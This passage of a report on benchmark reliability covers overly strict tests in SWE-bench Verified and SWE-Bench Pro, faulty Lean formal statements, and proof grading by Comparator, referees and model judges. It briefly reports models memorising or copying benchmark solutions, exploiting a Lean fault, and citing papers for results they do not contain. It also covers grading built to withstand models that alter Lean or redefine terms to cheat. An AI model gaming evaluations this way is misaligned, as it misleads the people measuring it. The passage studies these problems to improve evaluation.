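METR also warns against reading the results as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers couldn't run the automated checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human repairs.

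## When tests fail correct code

Hidden tests can be too strict because developers write them to confirm their own fix. A test may call a function that the fix added, or require the exact wording of a message. This causes no problems within the project, where the same people wrote the fix and the tests. But a model that has seen only the bug report may fix the bug with a different function name or message, and its patch then fails the tests.

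OpenAI quotes a SWE-bench task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user noticed that a function accepted an option called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. A developer could reasonably make the option work, remove it or warn users that it has no effect. The hidden test accepts only a warning with the exact wording the project's developers chose while discussing their own fix, and the model can't see that discussion.

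*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes a program whose help text left out one of its options. The function `usage()` printed this text. The project's developers changed the function to return the text as a string, and the hidden test checks that string. A language model auditing the task added the missing option but left the function printing the text. It reported that its patch corrected the help text but scored zero.

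Overly strict tests are harder to find than weak ones. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that one wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails may be wrong itself. Someone has to judge whether the failing patch does what the task statement requires.

### A missing name and two missing issues

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faulty tasks in detail. The first, pylint-4551, concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code giving the kind of value a variable holds. For `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show that `a` is a string.

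The developers' solution added a function, `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the task statement. If a model puts the same logic in a function called `read_hint`, Python stops at the import and runs none of the tests in that file, so the patch fails even if its logic is correct.

The second task, sympy-18199, concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds whole numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, *x* = 0 is one of the answers, but a user reported that the function left it out. The developers' pull request fixed this issue and two others and, according to its description, added support for values of *p* that aren't prime. The task statement contains only the report about zero, while the hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported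 issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI originally called the tests in the pylint task "narrow" and those in the SymPy task "wide". In July 2026 OpenAI renamed these categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts", so the second name now describes a flaw in the task statement instead of the tests. The author could fix the SymPy task by either removing the tests for the other two issues or adding those issues to the statement.

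### How OpenAI screened SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to exclude tasks whose tests reject correct code. In 2024 OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, selected at random. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear its statement was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings, so a 2 or 3 from one developer on either scale was enough to remove a task. It also removed tasks with other major faults.

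Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of the tasks and to the problem statement in 38.3%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. To get a final set of 500, it kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

GPT-4o's score with the best publicly available agent software rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on the new set. Part of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. This suggests that the screening had removed many nearly impossible tasks.

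The method depended on reviewers thinking of solutions that the tests would reject. They had time to study each project but weren't necessarily experts in it. A reviewer who couldn't think of an alternative to the developers' fix had no reason to object to the tests. Epoch AI later described the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as "relatively low".

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

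| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the statement doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

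The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because tasks with unfair tests are more common among those a model fails. Aggarwal and Hu used language models to look for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best agents had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had solved.

If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% would already be close to the maximum. But models do pass some of these tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, citing both the faulty tasks and evidence that models had memorised some of the fixes. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

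### The July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 731 of them public. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, knew that hidden tests could reject valid solutions and tried to prevent this by giving the model more information. They rewrote each problem description and added a list of requirements based on the tests. Where the tests needed particular classes or functions, they named them in an extra "interface" section.

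People also reviewed the tests, and the researchers dropped any that were irrelevant to the task or too broad. According to a summary of *SWE-Bench Pro* for the machine-learning conference ICML, a professional engineer reviewed every problem, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the problem could be solved. Some faults remained, and in a February 2026 note on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page, Scale AI says it has removed some tests that it never meant to include and others that had gone out of date, such as ones that required the year to be 2025.

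In its July audit, OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the task statement, tests and models' attempts for each of the 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then reviewed those in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell real gaps in a task's statement from gaps a developer could fill by following the project's conventions. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken.

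In the other review, five experienced engineers assessed each task. They formed an opinion from the statement, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI combined the results into an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so both counts leave out any faults the filter missed.

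OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories: overly strict tests, underspecified statements, tests that cover too little of the requested feature, and misleading statements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading statement in a task from the OpenLibrary project. The statement specified a single space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

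The two reviews disagreed most about tests that cover too little. The engineers named this as the most common fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agent-assisted review did so in about 30 (4.1%). This difference of 39 tasks could account for much of the 49-task gap between the two totals. The engineers also gave tasks multiple labels more often, which suggests that the agent-assisted review missed some secondary faults.

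In OpenAI's account, the engineers' labels overlapped with the categories the agents had chosen 74% of the time. "Not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks, so the disagreement was mostly about what was wrong with a task and how serious it was. The Decoder's report that the two sides "agreed in 74 percent of cases" could be misread as saying they disagreed about whether a quarter of the tasks were broken.

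### How models passed broken tasks

OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores above 70% must have passed some of the broken ones. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes. The agent-assisted review left only 531 tasks that it hadn't judged broken, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers' count leaves 482 tasks, which raises the minimum to 105.

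Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. Even if the model passed every task with this as its main fault, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or at least 36 by the engineers'.

A model can also pass an unfair test by guessing what the test requires. The pylint tests reject only patches that lack a function called `get_annotation`, and a model could choose that name by chance or because similar names appear nearby. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks in SWE-bench Verified that seem to work this way. Their language models flagged the tests for requirements such as an exact error message or a fixed list order. Human reviewers had found nothing wrong with these tasks, and nearly all the leading agents passed them, presumably by making the choices the tests required.

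Finally, the model may have memorized the fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task statement didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Strict tests make a leaked benchmark more misleading. When the tests accept only the name the developers chose, a model that remembers it passes, while an equally capable model that doesn't remember it probably fails. Remembering the name would give no advantage if the tests accepted any reasonable one. A high score also isn't evidence that the tasks are sound, since the model may have passed by remembering such names.

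Different settings probably account for about 18 points of the 57-point rise in scores. The starting figure of 23.3% matches GPT-5's score in the first version of the paper by Deng and colleagues. A later version gives GPT-5 a score of 41.8% at its "high" reasoning setting.

### Other audits of SWE-Bench Pro

Two months before OpenAI's audit, the company Datacurve measured how often the benchmark's tests misgraded actual submissions. According to VentureBeat, it picked 30 tasks at random and ran 10 configurations of leading models three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. The tests had rejected 24% of the patches it judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those it judged wrong.

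With these error rates, a model that solves 60% of the tasks would score 49%, with 45.6 points from correct patches (0.60 × 76%) and 3.4 from wrong ones (0.40 × 8.5%). But the rates come from only 30 tasks, and unfair tests on a single task can reject dozens of patches, so another 30 tasks might give quite different results. Datacurve also has an interest in the outcome, because it published the audit to promote its own benchmark, DeepSWE.

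Aggarwal and Hu's study has no competing benchmark, and their method is easier to check. They gave two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, the statement and hidden tests of each task. They asked each model whether the tests would pass every correct fix that might be written by competent developers who know the project but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. They flagged a task only if both answers were no.

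In a test on 206 tasks from earlier human reviews, the method flagged 89% of the tasks that people had found too strict and 4% of those that both people and agents had treated as sound. Most of these tasks were clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones.

The method flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The first figure is higher than the 82 tasks that OpenAI found, as one would expect if 82 is a lower bound. The main results for SWE-Bench Pro measure different things:

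| Audit | What the auditors examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 286 flagged tasks out of 731 | 27.4% of all tasks broken |
| OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 tasks | 34.1% of all tasks broken |
| Datacurve | Patches for 30 tasks | 24% of correct patches rejected, 8.5% of wrong ones accepted |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 tasks | 35% of tasks have overly strict tests |

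Aggarwal and Hu found overly strict tests in more tasks than OpenAI found to be broken for any reason. Their definition is broader, since it includes any test that rejects a reasonable fix, even one that few developers would write. Their models also couldn't see the project's code, so they may have flagged details that its conventions would settle. The 4% rate of wrong flags comes only from SWE-bench Verified, because there was no set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound. The 35% is therefore better read as the share of tasks worth checking by hand than as the share that are unfair in practice.

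All three audits of SWE-Bench Pro used language models at some stage and may share mistakes as a result. But the human engineers in OpenAI's audit were stricter than its agents, so there is no sign that the models exaggerated the problem there.

### Loosening the tests to see what passes

Aggarwal and Hu also tested their flags on SWE-bench Verified by running code. If a test is too strict, removing only the unfair requirement should let some failed patches pass. They collected 2,186 patches that the 30 best agents had written for flagged tasks. Each patch had failed the tests for the new behaviour but had broken nothing else. A language model then loosened the tests without seeing any of the patches.

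One flagged task was to stop Django from crashing when someone enters an extremely large year in a date form. The hidden test required the result to be the text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. A patch that returned the values the user entered, as Django already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

A loosened test still had to fail on the original code and pass on both the reference solution and the patches that had already passed. With the loosened tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed.

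Loosening any test will let more patches through, including wrong ones, so the researchers repeated the experiment on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. They had the language model loosen one requirement in each, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those patches were for five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original test had correctly rejected them.

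The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flagged tests reject some correct code. It doesn't show how much correct code they reject, because a patch that passes a loosened test may still be wrong in a way the test no longer checks. One of the two language models that flagged the tests also loosened them, so it wasn't an independent check.

If all 1,331 patches were correct, each agent's score would rise by between 6.6 and 12 percentage points, with a median of 9, and 28 of the 30 agents would change rank. These are upper bounds. The weak tests that Yu and colleagues found in the same benchmark inflate scores, so the two kinds of error partly cancel in an agent's overall score.

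### Remedies and what they cost

Removing the broken tasks is the easiest remedy, but many of them are among the hardest in the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best agents solve 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and 88% of the rest. Without the flagged tasks, the benchmark would have little room to distinguish strong models.

Another option is to rewrite the tests to check only behaviour that the statement asks for. In the pylint task, this would mean checking the diagram that pyreverse produces instead of importing `get_annotation`. A language model can write a first draft with little compute. Aggarwal and Hu's drafts took 110 calls for 108 tasks, with about 7,000 tokens of input and output per call. Making sure that the new tests aren't too loose takes more work. In a different pylint task, the loosened test accepted any absolute path containing the word "pylint", so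 a wrong answer such as `/tmp/pylint` would pass.

Anyone who loosens tests should try them on wrong patches as well as on several correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends the same for tests that have been made stricter. The most direct way to get varied correct patches is to have a few developers fix the bug independently, using only the task statement. If each fix takes two hours, three extra fixes for each of 500 tasks would take 3,000 hours, or more than a year and a half of one developer's work.

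Benchmark designers can instead leave the tests unchanged and state every requirement in the task description, as SWE-Bench Pro tries to do. A single added sentence makes the pylint task fair. But telling the model to write a function called `get_annotation` in a particular file also tells it where to work and how to organise the solution. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that, with this much detail, their benchmark measures whether a model can carry out a specified repair, not whether it can resolve ambiguity. Real bug reports are often ambiguous, so some users will care about the second ability. The remedy is also hard to apply completely. Aggarwal and Hu report that a later project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, revised 102 of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, 75 of them because the tests still enforced details that the description left open.

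OpenAI now favours having experienced developers write new tasks specifically for evaluation, which is more expensive. One example is DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 original tasks, each with a hand-written grader that checks observable behaviour and doesn't require a particular implementation. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

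According to VentureBeat, Datacurve's audit found that DeepSWE's graders rejected 1.1% of correct patches and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones. These rates are far lower than those for SWE-Bench Pro, but Datacurve was auditing its own product and used another sample of 30 tasks. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) ran all 113 reference solutions through their own graders, and four failed. The cause might be broken tasks, unreliable tests or a change in the software environment. The check took less than an hour and cost under a dollar, so any benchmark developer could run it before publication.

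Purpose-built benchmarks also tend to be small because each task takes so much work to write. For a model that scores 50%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of tasks is about 9 percentage points with 113 tasks and less than 4 points with 731. Running each model several times, as the DeepSWE leaderboard does, reduces the variation between runs but can't make up for having fewer tasks.

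## Checking proofs

A test checks a program on a few chosen inputs, while a mathematical proof covers every case. A grader that could reliably tell right proofs from wrong ones would therefore avoid both weak tests and overly strict ones. Proof assistants come close, but only for mathematics written in the assistant's own language. When a model writes its proof in ordinary prose, the evaluator must rely on expert referees or a model judge.

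### What Lean checks

In Lean, the language introduced in the first section, a complete theorem with its proof looks like this:

```lean
theorem restore (a b : Int) : (a - b) + b = a := by
  omega
```

The first line formally states that for any integers *a* and *b*, subtracting *b* from *a* and then adding it back gives *a*. The second line is the proof, which calls `omega`, one of Lean's tactics. Tactics are programs that search for proofs of a particular kind. Lean expands the result into a chain of elementary logical steps, and the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. A tactic can be long, complicated and faulty, but the kernel will reject any invalid chain a tactic produces. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely.

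In an evaluation, the model receives the formal statement and must supply the proof. The grader needs no reference solution, because the kernel accepts any valid proof.

The kernel doesn't check whether the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose the mathematician writes `Nat` instead of `Int` in `restore`, so that *a* and *b* are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero. Then 2 − 3 is 0, and (2 − 3) + 3 is 3 instead of 2. The law is now false as written, so every model will fail the task, including those that could easily prove the law for integers. The mathematician can fix the statement by going back to integers or by requiring that *b* is no larger than *a*.

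The same convention can make a false claim provable. The claim that *a* − *b* is never negative is false for integers, but Lean accepts a proof of it for natural numbers.

This happens in real benchmarks. One problem in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 statements, is to prove that the set of numbers *a*² + 1 lies strictly inside the set of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. The first set is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and the second contains all of these and also 1. But the formal statement uses natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero. When *b* is 1, 2 or 3, *b*² − 4*b* becomes 0 and the formula gives 5, so 1 and 2 disappear from the second set. The formal statement is false because the second set now lies inside the first.

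### Faults in formal statements

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used Lean benchmarks: FormalMath, miniF2F, ProofNet, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several exist in competing versions, so the auditors ran their checking programs on 13 variants. These contain 10,318 problems, many of which appear more than once.

The programs look for risky patterns. One, for example, finds subtractions of natural numbers and tries to prove that the second number is no larger than the first, issuing a warning if it can't. Others look for possible division by zero and for square roots of negative numbers, both of which Lean defines as zero.

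The audit produced 4,833 findings, which can't be read as an error rate because one statement can set off several warnings, the same problem can appear in several variants, and many warnings are harmless because the statement rules out the bad case in a way the program doesn't recognise. When the auditors had a language model review the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed 35% of them and kept all the confirmed faults.

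For 398 of the findings, the programs also produced machine-checked proof of a fault, such as numbers for which the statement is false. ProverBench accounts for 208 of these, apparently because its files set off 199 warnings about axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. If a benchmark file declares the claim to be proved as an axiom, a model can "prove" the claim by citing that axiom.

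Faults change scores in both directions:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero | Lowers it, because nobody can prove the statement |
| The statement is weaker than intended | A 1983 Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases of equality, but one miniF2F version leaves out the second part | Raises it, because the task is easier |
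| The assumptions contradict each other | A CombiBench problem assumed that a repeating pattern had no shorter period, but Lean counts zero as a period | Raises it, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction |

To measure the first effect, the auditors ran two small provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, on 20 problems with unprovable statements. Neither solved any. After the auditors corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover solved 3 and Kimina-Prover solved 2. A stronger prover would presumably have gained more, since it would also have scored zero on the faulty statements.

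Repairing weak statements had the opposite effect, with the provers the auditors tested having lower pass rates on a corrected version of ProofNet than on the original. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and if their effects cancel, the average score will look reasonable even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

A weak statement can also lead to a mistaken claim of discovery. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, worked without human help to prove a Lean version of Problem 124, a question the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recounts, from a 2025 blog post by Alexeev, that the Lean statement was weaker than the question Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because it did establish the formal statement. An unexpectedly easy proof of a hard problem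 is a good reason to reread the statement.

### Checking that a statement is faithful

Programs that look for risky patterns miss most faults of meaning. A program can't easily notice a missing condition, because the remaining statement may still be sensible mathematics. In one variant of ProofNet, the audit proved faults in only 5 of 371 statements. Another 2026 audit, *Ground False*, compared the original ProofNet statements with the textbook exercises behind them, and its labels mark 204 of 367 statements as incorrect, according to *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026).

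Language models can compare the two versions, but they also make mistakes. Mei and Douglas therefore combined them with mechanical checks. One model reads the Lean statement without its comments and translates it back into English, and another compares the translation with the source. A third review compares the Lean statement with the source directly. Where possible, a program also tests the statement numerically at sample points.

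The last check replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary claim and runs the same proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the proof doesn't depend on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other.

Mei and Douglas give an example from a reference work on mathematical functions. The source lists the zeros of a function in order of absolute value, but the Lean statement assumed that their real parts increased. No list of all the zeros has that property, so the assumptions were contradictory. The check with the arbitrary conclusion found the fault, but the language models and every other method in the comparison judged the statement faithful.

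On ProofNet, the combined method accepted 153 statements, of which 14 (9.2%) were wrong according to the labels. GPT-5.5 alone accepted 176, of which 26 (14.8%) were wrong. The combined method also rejected more of the correct statements, 14.7% against 8.0%. Benchmark authors can usually accept this, because a person can review the rejected statements. But they can't assume the accepted statements are correct if nearly one in ten is still wrong.

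The numerical check can also find errors in the source. One statement in another collection was a faithful translation of a false theorem, and the check found a counterexample that the language models had missed. But numerical checks don't work for every statement, and the check for contradictory assumptions needs a finished proof, which an open problem doesn't have.

### A strict set-up for open problems

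FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, consists of 68 conjectures that were open the month before. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected them for their interest and difficulty. He and Adamczewski designed the grading to withstand a model that tries to cheat.

Fifty of the formal statements come from Formal Conjectures, an open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. An automated system wrote the other 18 statements, and Bloom reviewed each against the original problem. Either a proof or a disproof counts.

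A separate program called Comparator grades the submission. It comes from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, and it works as follows:

1. The harness takes only the text of the proof from the environment in which the model worked. If the model has altered its copy of Lean, the altered copy stays behind.
2. Comparator compiles the trusted statement and the submission separately, inside a sandbox that restricts what their code can do.
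3. It checks that the submission proves the identical statement, with identical definitions. This stops a model from redefining "prime", for instance, to make a conjecture about primes easy.
4. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms. A proof with a gap fails here, because Lean fills gaps marked `sorry` by adding an axiom.
5. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again, without relying on anything that Lean reported while the model was working.

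The fresh kernel check matters because Lean's other software can report success when the kernel has not checked the theorem. Before Lean 4.20, a fault involving the tactic `apply?` made this possible. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this fault, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*.

Each of these safeguards covers a different risk:

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
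|---|---|---|
| Fresh kernel check | The proof establishes the formal statement | A fault in the kernel, Comparator or the sandbox |
| Identical statement and definitions | The model proved the benchmark's statement and not an easier one | The benchmark's statement is itself wrong |
| Permitted axioms only | The model didn't assume the result | The conjecture may be impossible to settle from these axioms |
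| Proof of the negation also counts | A false conjecture is still a solvable task | A mistranslated statement may be easy to disprove |
| Expert review of the statement | Nothing with certainty, but it is the main defence against a change of meaning | The expert overlooks a convention such as subtraction stopping at zero |

A faulty statement can lower scores on a benchmark that accepts only proofs, but raise them on one that also accepts disproofs. Nobody can prove the natural-number version of `restore`, but a model can disprove it with the counterexample *a* = 2, *b* = 3. If a faulty statement was meant to express a well-known conjecture, disproving it may look like disproving the conjecture. Someone therefore has to compare each solution with the original problem before announcing it.

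Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture and proved another, for a score of 3%. It also disproved a third in the same run, but this didn't count because it cost $405 at the model's actual prices. The other four models scored zero.

The low scores partly reflect how hard it is to write research mathematics in Lean. A model that finds a correct argument still fails if it doesn't turn it into a complete formal proof within the limits. The argument may use standard results that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the model then has to prove those first. This can cost more than the argument itself, and it comes out of the same $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

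The benchmark's web page, which Adamczewski and Bloom's paper accompanies, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI can still compare future models fairly by leaving out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends.

### Expert referees

Much research mathematics is still too much work to formalize in Lean, and some of it uses concepts that Mathlib doesn't define. The First Proof project grades written proofs instead. *First Proof* (2026), the paper on the project's first set of problems, says that a human expert currently has to assess the answers.

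*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first formal benchmark, a set of ten problems that each had a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers gave four AI systems 24 hours to work on them without human help. Referees received the submissions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so they didn't know which system had written which proof.

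The project used four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. A proof passed if it received either of the top two, so a passing proof could contain a few errors that were easy to correct. Seven of the ten problems had a passing proof from at least one of the four systems, but any single system may have solved fewer.

The referees' reports help explain why such proofs are hard to grade. The AI systems often wrote out the routine parts in great detail but covered the most difficult steps only briefly. Some attributed a key step to "standard arguments", and some cited papers for results that weren't in them. A reader has to know the field well to notice that the missing step is the hard part of the proof.

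Experts also disagree. To get a set of proofs with clear verdicts, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) took the 39 submissions, left out those from one of the four systems, and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed. This left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. Each system had submitted nine or ten proofs, so the referees must have disagreed on 13 or 14 of the remaining 29 or 30. Some of these disagreements may have been about how serious an error was, not whether there was one. The rate of disagreement might also have been lower with the excluded system's proofs, since they contained many errors.

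First Proof changed its scoring for the third batch, released on 14 October 2026. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a system that declines a problem gets zero, so a bad proof can score worse than no proof. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the design accounts for the burden of reading an incorrect proof. Referees spend as much time on a system that submits ten confident but wrong proofs as on one that solves everything.

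A score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the academic system ProofCouncil had 9 correct proofs out of 10, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3 and Humanize none. Siege declined five of the problems. With only ten problems, the margin of error for a system that solves 80% is about 25 percentage points, so the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance. The results also can't be used to measure progress since the second batch, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

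### Model judges for written proofs

A model judge can check a final answer by comparing it with a reference, but to check a proof it has to follow the argument, even if nobody has used that argument before. It can fail by missing a gap or by objecting to a step that any specialist would accept.

Sun tried to reduce the first kind of error by splitting the proof into steps and making the judge write out each one in more detail. The judge has to label every fact it uses as coming from earlier in the proof, outside literature or basic background knowledge. Outside results need a proof or a precise source. The judge accepts the proof only if it can verify every step, and rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or stops making progress.

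Sun tested the method on 21 proofs of problems from First Proof's first batch. It rejected all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. Over three runs, GPT-5.4 with an ordinary prompt rejected an average of 7.67 flawed proofs and accepted an average of 8.33 valid ones. Sun reverses the usual terminology and calls an accepted flawed proof a "false negative", so the new method had none.

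The sample is too small to show that the method never accepts a bad proof. A judge that accepts a quarter of flawed proofs would still reject ten flawed proofs in a row about 6% of the time. A simpler method, in which the model read the proof one sentence at a time, also judged 18 of the 21 correctly. It passed one flawed proof and failed two correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when Sun only asked it to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from public discussions of these problems, which would make its result unreliable.

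The method's three false failures came from unstated conventions. For example, one proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. Specialists assume that these entries are positive, but the stated conditions allowed them to be zero, so the judge rejected the proof. Adding such conventions to the task statement would help both the judge and the model writing the proof.

*AdvancedMathBench* is a larger test, with 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Models then judged the same proofs. The last two columns below show the pass rate each judge would produce if 20% or 50% of the proofs were valid.

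| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Pass rate, 20% valid | Pass rate, 50% valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 37% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 39% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 69% | 79% |

The researchers deliberately kept proofs that were hard to judge, so these error rates are probably higher than on ordinary submissions. Still, a lenient judge can badly inflate the scores of weak models. At these rates, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, a model that proved a fifth of the theorems would appear to prove more than two-thirds.

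The types of error also differ. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about a conventional omission or a choice of notation. It accepted 112 invalid proofs. About two-thirds of these contained reasoning errors, such as circular arguments, unjustified leaps and false claims. Another 22% had structural errors, such as an unfinished argument. To find such errors, a judge has to keep track of what the whole proof needs, not just check each line by itself.

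A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts' analysis. The difference doesn't affect a simple pass rate, but it matters if the evaluator uses the explanations to decide which verdicts to trust, or if a developer uses them to improve the model.

To grade proofs at scale, the researchers trained a judge model on about 2,000 expert annotations, along with repaired proofs. They run the judge eight times on each proof and accept it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. On 94 proofs held out of training, the judge accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and 15.0% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the valid proofs and 20.0% of the invalid ones.

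Most of the improvement came from training. Without the repeated runs, the judge accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of invalid ones. If the eight runs made independent errors, requiring all of them to agree would eliminate nearly every false pass but also reject about four-fifths of the valid proofs. The actual changes were only 8 and 2 percentage points. The runs evidently tend to make the same mistakes, as panels of judges do when they compare final answers.

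### Choosing between the routes

The three ways of grading proofs differ in cost, in the mathematics they cover and in how far an evaluator can trust a pass:

| Route | Cost | Coverage | Certainty of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean with Comparator | Cheap to run, but someone has to write and review every statement, and the model has to formalise its argument | Statements that Mathlib or short added definitions can express | Very high for the formal statement, lower for the problem it represents |
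| Expert referees | Two or three specialists per proof, for every new system | Any proof that a specialist can follow | High, but referees may disagree |
| Model judge | A few model calls per proof | Any written proof | Lowest, with 15% to 62% of invalid proofs accepted in *AdvancedMathBench* |

Lean is the best choice for comparing many models on the same problems, because the statements only have to be checked once, but it is poor for measuring whether models can find good arguments in fields that Mathlib barely covers. Referees suit a small number of important results. The 39 submissions in First Proof's second batch needed between 78 and 117 referee reports, and a benchmark with hundreds of problems would need thousands.

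A model judge can reduce the referees' work by screening the proofs first. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 proofs are valid, and that the judge has the same error rates as the trained judge in *AdvancedMathBench*. It would accept 159 valid proofs and 120 invalid ones, so the referees would read 279 proofs instead of 1,000. They could remove the invalid ones, but they would miss the 41 valid proofs that the judge rejected unless they also read rejected proofs.

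## Running the evaluation without faults or shortcuts

Even a sound grader gives wrong verdicts if something goes wrong while the model is working. A correct program fails if the computer runs out of memory before the model has saved it, and a model that finds the published solution online passes without solving anything. Both problems are worst for agents, because each run depends on a whole computer system. Agents work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results.

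### Faults that fail correct work

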